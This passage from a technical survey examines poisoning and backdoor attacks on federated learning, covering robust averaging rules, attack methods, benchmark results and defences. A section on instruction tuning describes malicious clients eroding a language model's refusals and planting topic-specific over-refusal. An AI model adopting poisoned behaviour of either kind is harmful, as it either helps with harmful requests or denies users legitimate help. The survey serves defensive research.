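Yin and colleagues tested both rules on 40 clients that trained a logistic regression to recognise digits. Two of the clients had swapped their labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with a plain average, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

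Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's whole update. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If there are n clients and at most f are malicious, the server gives each update a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

It then applies the update with the lowest score. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The scores are 0.05 for 0.9, 0.02 for 1.0, 0.02 for 1.1, 0.05 for 1.2 and more than 20,000 for −100. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and ties go to the lower-numbered client, so the server uses 1.0. Because distant updates do not count, a malicious client can no longer help an accomplice by sending an extreme value. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so it allows up to 48 malicious clients out of 100.

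Krum uses a single update, which wastes the other honest clients' work. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates. It usually performs better than Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Another rule, Bulyan, runs Krum repeatedly and then applies a kind of trimmed mean to the selected updates. It tolerates only about a quarter of the clients being malicious.

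The proofs behind these limits hold only under strict conditions. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the proof for Krum requires an honest client's gradient to differ from the true one by less than about 3% of the true gradient's length. Gradients from small batches usually vary far more than that. The proof for the median requires more clients than the model has parameters, which rules out almost any neural network. Both proofs also assume all honest clients draw their data from the same source.

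### Small deviations that the rules accept

Because a useful rule must accept the normal differences between honest updates, a malicious client can send an update that is wrong but no more unusual than an honest one. Yin and colleagues proved that no rule can prevent all of the resulting damage. The unavoidable error grows in proportion to the malicious share of clients and shrinks as each client holds more data.

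In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the attacker uses its own clients' honest updates to estimate the mean and standard deviation of every parameter. All the malicious clients then send the same update, which shifts every parameter from its mean by, say, one standard deviation. About one honest value in six would lie further out on the same side, so no single value looks suspicious. But the malicious deviations all push the same way, so they don't cancel out as random honest deviations mostly do.

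Krum is especially vulnerable because honest updates lie far apart when a model has many parameters. Suppose there are 10,000 parameters, and honest values for each vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest updates are typically √(2 × 10,000) × 0.01 = 1.41 apart. A malicious update that shifts every parameter by half a standard deviation from the honest mean is √(1.25 × 10,000) × 0.01 = 1.12 away from a typical honest one, so it gets a lower, and therefore better, score. Identical copies from other malicious clients lower its score further.

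Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with about a fifth of 51 clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack cut that accuracy by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. Under the plain average, it cut accuracy by only 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift. A server still can't rely on plain averaging, since one client sending −100 would ruin the average.

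Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed malicious updates for specific averaging rules. Their attacker estimates whether honest clients would raise or lower each parameter, then pushes it the other way. If honest clients would raise a parameter, the attack on the median or the trimmed mean sends values three to four standard deviations below the mean, which is probably just under the lowest honest value. Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large step in the wrong direction and halves it until it expects Krum to select the resulting update. The other malicious clients send near-copies of that update to make that more likely.

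The next table gives error rates when 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the attacker knew only those clients' data. The models were neural networks. The breast-cancer dataset is tabular, with 30 measurements of each patient's cells.

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | Breast cancer, no attack | Breast cancer, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 3% | 17% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
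| Median | 6% | 28% | 3% | 17% |

Fang and colleagues suggest that error rates may depend on how many features the data have. The breast-cancer task also has only two classes, so random guessing would be wrong half the time, compared with 90% of the time for ten digits. The attacks worked only when more than 10–15% of the clients were malicious. Swapping labels had no effect on the digit classifier trained with Krum.

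The Min-Max attack, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced in 2021, doesn't depend on the server's averaging rule. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the attacker starts from the average honest update and moves against the direction of learning as far as possible, while keeping the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

Suppose two honest clients send the updates (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and they are 4 apart. The attacker can send (−2.46, 0), which is also 4 from each of them. The average of all three is (−0.15, 0), so the model moves in the opposite direction from the honest average, although no update is an outlier by distance.

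The attack works only if the honest updates differ a lot relative to how far they move the model. If the honest clients send (4, 2) and (4, −2), the same constraint stops the attacker at (0.54, 0), which still points the right way and only slows training. This may explain why *FedReview* (2024) found Min-Max ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence. Earlier tests mostly used single gradients or updates from a few training steps, whereas clients that train for longer tend to move further in a common direction.

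### How many malicious clients are plausible

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that researchers attacking robust rules typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 per phone. Someone who could take over that many existing phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider with that much access to the app could probably control the server too.

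For phones, they consider data poisoning realistic on up to 0.1% of clients, and model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone, on up to 0.01%. They also designed a stronger model-poisoning attack, which trains the model to increase its errors and then scales the update to get past the server's averaging rule.

The table gives the shared model's accuracy with a plain average. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. Purchase is a tabular dataset of shopping records with 600 yes/no columns. The model sorts each record into one of 100 classes.

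| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these numbers. For FEMNIST, its results section gives losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, but the table's figures, which come from the paper's introduction, imply 2 and 10. The last CIFAR-10 test is also unclear, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

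Robust rules did better. With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a simple limit on update size, attacks at these shares lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three datasets. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss was below one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and the size limit lost less than five points. The size limit also needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, which has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 clients.

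The evidence for robust rules is stronger than for plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, a single malicious update could permanently ruin the model, so a server would get the reported accuracy only if it had kept an earlier copy.

The malicious clients also rarely took part. In the FEMNIST test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so three or four malicious clients would be picked two or three times in total over 500 rounds. If a server picked 5,000 phones per round from a large population with the same malicious share, about 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective against plain averaging. The effectiveness of robust rules depends mainly on the share of malicious clients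 in a round, which stays the same on average as rounds get larger.

In federations of institutions, they found that poisoned data had no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning there because they considered a lasting break-in unlikely, given that banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software. But if one of ten hospitals were compromised, the attacker would control 10% of the clients, close to the share at which the attacks by Fang and colleagues began to work. A small federation therefore has more reason to use a robust averaging rule than a keyboard app does.

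### When honest clients look like outliers

The median can also discard useful updates from unusual but honest clients, as Krum did with the WOW Airlines photographs. Suppose two of five clients use a certain word and each sends an update of 5 for that word's parameter, while the other three send 0. The average is 2, but the median is 0, so the model doesn't learn the word.

Some rules reduce accuracy far more than others. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with the images divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. A plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it learns from one client per round. In most of the tests by Fang and colleagues, error rates under attack rose as the clients' data became less alike, though with Krum they went up and down.

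*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) uses voting instead of searching for outliers. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model in each group, and takes a vote among the models on every prediction. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. If 15 of 20 models give the right answer and five give the same wrong one, four malicious clients in different groups could at worst change the vote to 11 against 9, which would still produce the right answer.

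Random grouping works poorly when clients hold different classes, because some groups may have no images of some classes. Nakada and colleagues have every client train briefly and send an update, which the server uses to infer which clients have similar data. The server then spreads similar clients across the groups so that each group has as many kinds of data as possible. On image classification, this method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping and improved robustness to actual attacks by about 11%.

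The guarantee takes the groups as given. A malicious client could send a misleading first update to influence the grouping, and the experiments only partly address this. The method also assumes all clients take part in every round.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation prevents the server from applying any of these rules directly. In the five-client example, the server would receive only the total, −95.8. It could tell that something was wrong, but without the individual values it could not find the median or compute the distances that Krum uses.

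Cryptography can get around this, since Krum and Multi-Krum need only the distances between updates to choose which to keep. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds Multi-Krum into a secure aggregation protocol. A limit on update size is simpler to combine with secure aggregation because it doesn't require comparing clients. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, such a limit was a sufficient defense when attackers made up a plausible share of clients.

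The voting method of Nakada and colleagues only partly resolves the conflict. The server has to see every client's first update to form the groups. After that, it could in principle use secure aggregation within each group, because the vote compares the groups' models, not the clients' updates.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. Only three listed a robust rule: IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. Five of the nine industrial platforms did not offer secure aggregation, so their servers could inspect individual updates, but of those five only FedScope listed a robust rule that would use this access.

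## Malicious clients compared on images, text and tables

Most of the poisoning results so far come from images, and each team chose its own number of clients, share of attackers and training settings. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues ran the same backdoor attacks on images, text and tables under common settings. Several attacks stayed strong on photographs and text, but on tables only one was consistently effective, and only on one of the two datasets. The models and the number of classes also changed with the type of data, so the difference may not be due to the tables themselves.

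### Six datasets under common settings

Chen and colleagues used two datasets of each type, and built a software library called TFLlib for the tests.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 10 | ResNet-18 | 2,000 |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters | 62 | ResNet-18 | 2,000 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | TinyBERT | 500 |
| AG News | News articles | 4 | TinyBERT | 500 |
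| Purchase100 | Shopping records, 600 yes/no columns | 100 | Fully connected | 500 |
| Texas100 | Hospital stays, 6,170 yes/no columns | 100 | Fully connected | 500 |

In every test, 100 clients held the data, and the server picked ten per round. Each selected client made five passes over its data in batches of 64. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and the server combined updates with FedAvg, without a robust aggregation rule.

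In the "ideal" setting, all clients have a similar mix of classes, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the "practical" setting, each client gets a random mix of classes, slower devices train for fewer passes, and some updates never reach the server. FEMNIST keeps its natural division by writer in both settings. The practical setting is fairly mild, since most clients have examples of many classes, whereas McMahan and colleagues used clients with examples of only two digits.

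Four of the attacks also appear in the single-client case: model replacement, the split trigger, backdoors on rare inputs, and Neurotoxin. Two more, CerP and A3FL, ran only on images. In CerP, colluding clients make their individual updates look ordinary, and in A3FL the attacker adjusts the trigger to suit the current shared model.

Chen and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting only a backdoor's success rate in the last round. They report its mean and standard deviation over the last tenth of training, along with the model's ordinary accuracy over the same rounds. If the success rate alternates between 90% and 10%, the last round might show 90%, but the mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 40 points, so an attacker can't rely on the backdoor working on a particular day.

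### What survived the practical setting

In the ideal setting, several attacks had nearly perfect success on many of the datasets. Their success rates differed more in the practical setting. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10, IMDB and AG News. On Texas100, the rare-input attack remained consistently effective, while the split trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker at every share of malicious clients.

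On Purchase100, the split trigger reached a high success rate at one proportion of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same proportion. The high success rate may not indicate a working backdoor, because a model that gave every record the attacker's label would have a success rate of 100% and, with 100 equally common classes, an accuracy of 1%. Model replacement was largely ineffective on this dataset.

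Attack success also varied a lot from round to round on both tabular datasets and both image datasets. Raising the share of malicious clients often failed to raise the success rate, and sometimes lowered it. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are unreliable in practice. They don't report repeated runs, though, so some of the variation between settings could be due to chance.

TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks such as Min-Max, but Chen and colleagues left out those results as incomplete. They don't specify the triggers, the target labels or the share of poisoned examples, so it is hard to tell whether a trigger in a table was as strong a signal to the model as one in a photograph.

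### Why the tables might have been harder

Several explanations fit these results, and the study can't separate them. The number of classes may matter, because a film review has only two possible labels and a shopping record has 100. With two labels, the attacker needs to push the model across only one boundary. The models also differ. TinyBERT had been pretrained on text, and a language model may need only small changes to its weights to learn to respond to an unusual phrase.

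Tables may also offer fewer places to hide a trigger. As the next-word backdoors showed, a phrase that no honest client uses affects parameters that honest training seldom changes. In a table of yes/no columns, both values of any cell are common, so a trigger has to be an unusual combination of values, and honest clients keep changing the weights for each column in it. The rare-input attack's success on Texas100 fits this idea, because honest clients would have few similar records to correct the wrong label.

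All of this is conjecture. Researchers could settle part of it by training the same fully connected network on tables with two, ten and 100 classes, using triggers that cover the same number of columns.

### How often attackers take part

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers take part far too often in earlier studies. They calculate that 71 of 100 clients would have to be malicious for the ten selected each round to include at least four attackers 99% of the time. This treats each selection as independent, but a server doesn't pick the same client twice in one round, and allowing for that lowers the number to 69.

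Few attacks need four attackers in nearly every round, and model replacement needs only one attacker in one round. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, about 67% of rounds include at least one of them. Only about one round in 120 includes at least four, which is an obstacle for an attack that splits its trigger into four pieces that have to arrive in the same round.

They also put the chance of attacking for five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That is correct for one particular client and five particular rounds. With ten malicious clients, the chance that all five rounds include at least one of them is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, such a run is almost certain.

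The practical setting still gives the attacker some unrealistic advantages. A single malicious client would take part about 50 times in 500 rounds, whereas a real phone might join once. A 1% share of malicious clients is also ten times the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones.

### Scaled updates and what platforms offer

Chen and colleagues exclude scaled updates from their practical threat model because scaling harms ordinary accuracy and a server that sees individual updates could detect it. Secure aggregation would hide the scaling, but they note that five industrial platforms in their survey don't offer it.

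The survey supports this argument less well than it appears to from the count alone. It describes two of the five platforms, Google's and Microsoft's, only as research simulators. The other three offer homomorphic encryption, which can also hide individual updates because it lets a server add up encrypted numbers without reading them.

Excluding scaling also makes the model replacement results hard to interpret, because model replacement depends on scaling. The attack may have done so badly on Purchase100 because its updates weren't scaled. The team describes the attack as scaled in one place but rules out scaling in another, and doesn't give the scaling factor.

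More of the platforms offer privacy protections than defenses against poisoning. All 14 support FedAvg, and 12 offer differential privacy, but only three list a robust aggregation rule. These figures count available features and do not show how many operators turn them on.

### A second benchmark on images and text

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also compared backdoors planted by randomly selected attackers, and they did test robust rules. They first trained each model without attackers, then made 10% of the clients malicious for 300 rounds. These clients poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each batch. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 of those rounds. In A3FL and IBA, the attacker optimises the trigger against the shared model.

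| Trigger | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | CIFAR-10, Krum | FEMNIST, plain average | FEMNIST, trimmed mean | FEMNIST, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 82.6% | 5.1% | 65.2% | 85.6% | 0.2% |
| Split pattern | 37.8% | 42.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 100% | 31.9% | 60.1% | 86.2% | 3.4% |
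| IBA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 100% |

An attack's success can vary as much between two datasets of the same type as between two types of data. The rare-input attack was twice as successful on handwriting as on photographs, while A3FL did much better on photographs. Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale images leave the attacker less room to optimise a trigger.

They attribute the split pattern's weakness to random client selection, which means its pieces no longer arrive together. That can't fully explain it, because on FEMNIST the server picked 30 clients per round, so about a third of rounds had four or more attackers, yet the split pattern had almost no effect.

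On CIFAR-10, the optimised triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything. Part of their success therefore comes from the model's existing vulnerability to well-chosen patterns, and a fair measure of the backdoor would subtract the success rate before poisoning.

The trimmed mean appears to make most of the attacks stronger, but this may come from the settings. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-pattern backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack ended with the plain average, compared with 20 with the trimmed mean. Dao and colleagues found that a lower server learning rate makes a backdoor slower to take hold and slower to fade. If the plain average used a lower rate than the trimmed mean, that alone could explain why most attacks were weaker under the plain average and why the backdoor lasted longer.

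Krum stopped the fixed and split patterns but lowered ordinary accuracy on FEMNIST by 6.6 percentage points. Another rule, which adjusts the server's learning rate separately for each parameter, also stopped most attacks on FEMNIST, but the model it produced was right only 27.9% of the time, so its success against the attacks means little.

On text, the team tested only model replacement. One model predicted the next word of Reddit comments, and the other classified tweets as positive or negative. Both backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, even 200 rounds after the attack ended. These results don't show that text is more vulnerable than images, because the text attackers scaled their updates and poisoned all of their examples. When the image attackers also scaled their updates and all took part in a single round, the fixed pattern worked 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwriting.

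Dao and colleagues also found errors in published attack code. The A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Neurotoxin's evaluation used the same poisoned data for training and testing. In the new tests, Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether the malicious clients shared a dataset. When their data differed, they avoided different parameters, so together they changed many that honest clients also use.

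### Poisoned instruction tuning

The text models in both benchmarks are small and do one narrow task. Companies also fine-tune large language models on examples of requests and good answers (instruction tuning). Federated learning lets them use examples that their owners won't share, but a malicious client can then change the model's general behavior without a trigger.

Ye and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that malicious clients can weaken a model's refusal to help with harmful requests by training on examples in which an assistant complies. Software can generate such examples. The server can't easily tell malicious clients from honest ones by comparing their models, because all of them are learning to follow instructions. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also describes existing defences as unstable on large language model updates, and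 proposes training small classifiers to recognise malicious parameter changes.

Ye and colleagues therefore repair the model after training. The server uses a language model to generate safe examples and fine-tunes the shared model on them before release. The server doesn't need to see individual updates, so this defense should also work with secure aggregation.

Malicious clients can also train a shared model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic, as *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) showed. In its experiments, each client held 500 examples, 3% of them for safety training, and 1% to 20% of clients were malicious. The model kept high safety scores, although safety and helpfulness began to fall when 20% were malicious. Safety tests check for harmful answers, and a model that refuses too much gives fewer of them. For the same reason, the repair by Ye and colleagues might not remove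 this attack. To detect it, a server would have to test the model with harmless questions on many topics.

Honest clients can cause the same damage. *FedDetox* (2026) considers clients whose chat logs or web text happen to contain hateful or dangerous material. Training on that material erodes the model's safety. A defence that looks for dishonest clients wouldn't address this, so the paper proposes filtering the data on each device.

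### When parties hold different columns

In all of these attacks, each client has complete examples with their labels. In vertical federated learning, the parties instead hold different columns about the same people. An insurer might know which customers were high risk, while a fitness tracker company has their activity data and a clinic has their test results.

The insurer is the label holder. Each of the other parties runs its columns through its own network and sends the insurer the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding. The insurer joins the embeddings and feeds them to a final network that predicts the risk. During training, the insurer computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each number in each embedding, and sends each party the part for its embedding. The party uses this to improve its network.

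Here the attacker is the tracker company, which has no labels and so can't relabel its examples. But it is still involved when the model makes predictions, because the insurer needs the company's embedding for every new applicant.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, use that second fact to attack without poisoning the training. The attacker trains honestly and keeps its embeddings. Embeddings of people with the same label tend to form clusters, so the attacker needs only one labelled example per class to guess which cluster belongs to which class. When it wants a particular prediction, it sends the centre of that class's cluster in place of the person's real embedding.

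The other parties' honest embeddings can still outweigh the fake one, so the attacker multiplies the fake by some factor. Suppose the final network adds up one number from each of three parties and approves an applicant if the total is above zero. Two honest parties send −1 and −2, and the attacker's typical value for approved applicants is 2. If the attacker sends 2, the total is −1 and the insurer rejects the applicant. Doubling the value to 4 raises the total to 1, so the insurer approves the applicant. Liu and colleagues recommend a factor slightly above the ratio of honest to malicious parties. They also add a little noise so that the fakes aren't identical.

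This attack puts no hidden behaviour in the model, although it is called a triggerless backdoor. The attacker misreports its data at prediction time, so defences that look for tampering during training mostly have nothing to detect.

Liu and colleagues compared their attack with three earlier ones that plant triggers during training. The next table shows success rates with one attacker among four parties (three for Criteo, a tabular dataset of online advertisements).

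| Data | Liu and colleagues' attack | Best earlier attack | Model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 2.1% | 96.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 11.6% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 9.2% | 65.2% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 88.5% | 4.9% | 56.5% |
| Criteo (table) | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |

Class balance may explain why all four attacks scored nearly 100% on Criteo, so the result may not mean that tables are the easiest target. In the tests of the earlier attacks, the models correctly labelled more than 99% of the records in the target class but only 77.5% of all records. They must have been giving many other records the target label anyway, which would leave an attack little to change.

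The attack weakens as more parties join, and on CINIC-10 its success fell to 54% with 32 parties. Several attackers can compensate by working together. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025), malicious parties pooled their columns and voted on which examples to poison, without using the label holder's gradients. Success was 30% higher than for earlier attacks, and rose as more of the attackers could communicate directly. All five datasets consisted of images.

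The multiplied embeddings are unusually large, which can help the label holder notice them. Liu and colleagues tested a check that replaces any embedding larger than the largest one the same party sent in training. It cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% on MNIST and 6.6% on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 36% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CINIC-10, where honest embeddings vary more. They did not test the check on Criteo.

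### Tables that behave differently from each other

Splitting a photograph's pixels at random poorly represents companies that hold different records. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested nine attacks on datasets whose columns come from separate sources. The nine did not include the attack by Liu and colleagues.

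The reported success rate includes records that already belong to the target class and is averaged over every choice of target, so a trigger that did nothing would score 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. The table compares the nine attacks with that baseline.

| Dataset | Data | Classes | Trigger with no effect | Median attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images | 10 | 10% | 57% | 92% |
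| Satellite | Images | 4 | 25% | 28% | 100% |
| PTB-XL | Mixed | 5 | 20% | 33% | 99% |
| KUHAR | Table | 18 | 6% | 8% | 72% |
| Vehicle | Table | 3 | 33% | 90% | 96% |
| NUSWIDE | Table | 2 | 50% | 94% | 100% |

KUHAR and Vehicle make the most useful comparison because both are tables divided between two parties, and Zhao and colleagues used the same network design for both. The median attack barely beat the baseline on KUHAR but worked nine times out of ten on Vehicle. The type of data can't explain that gap. The number of classes might, although Vehicle also has nearly four times as many records. If the number of classes does explain it, the 100 classes in Purchase100 and Texas100 may have affected Chen and colleagues' results more than the fact that both datasets are tables.

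Class size also affects how well an attack works. On the satellite images, almost every attack worked best when it targeted the most common class. Timing can matter even more. One attack on Vehicle fell from 100% success to zero within two passes through the data, then returned to 100% two passes later.

Success rates for the same attack also differ between studies. On CIFAR-10 with few parties, Liu and colleagues measured 99% success for the VILLAIN attack and 16% for an attack by He and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues measured 10% for VILLAIN and 88% for the attack by He and colleagues. The two studies used different networks, training settings and definitions of success, so neither ranking is safe to apply to a new system.

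Zhao and colleagues conclude that no existing attack is practical, because all nine need some knowledge of the task or its labels, which the label holder has no duty to share. Liu and colleagues consider a few labelled examples easy to obtain, which seems more plausible for an attacker with a motive. A tracker company that wants certain applicants approved already knows what the insurer is deciding, and it could learn one outcome from a single customer, though it might not be able to get an example of each of 18 classes.

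When an attack had a high success rate, the label holder could use the size of the embeddings to tell malicious ones from honest ones almost perfectly. The eight defences that Zhao and colleagues tested made poor use of this difference. One cut the average attack success rate on Vehicle from 74% to 34%, about what a trigger with no effect would score, but it also reduced the model's performance on ordinary records from 84% to 22%.
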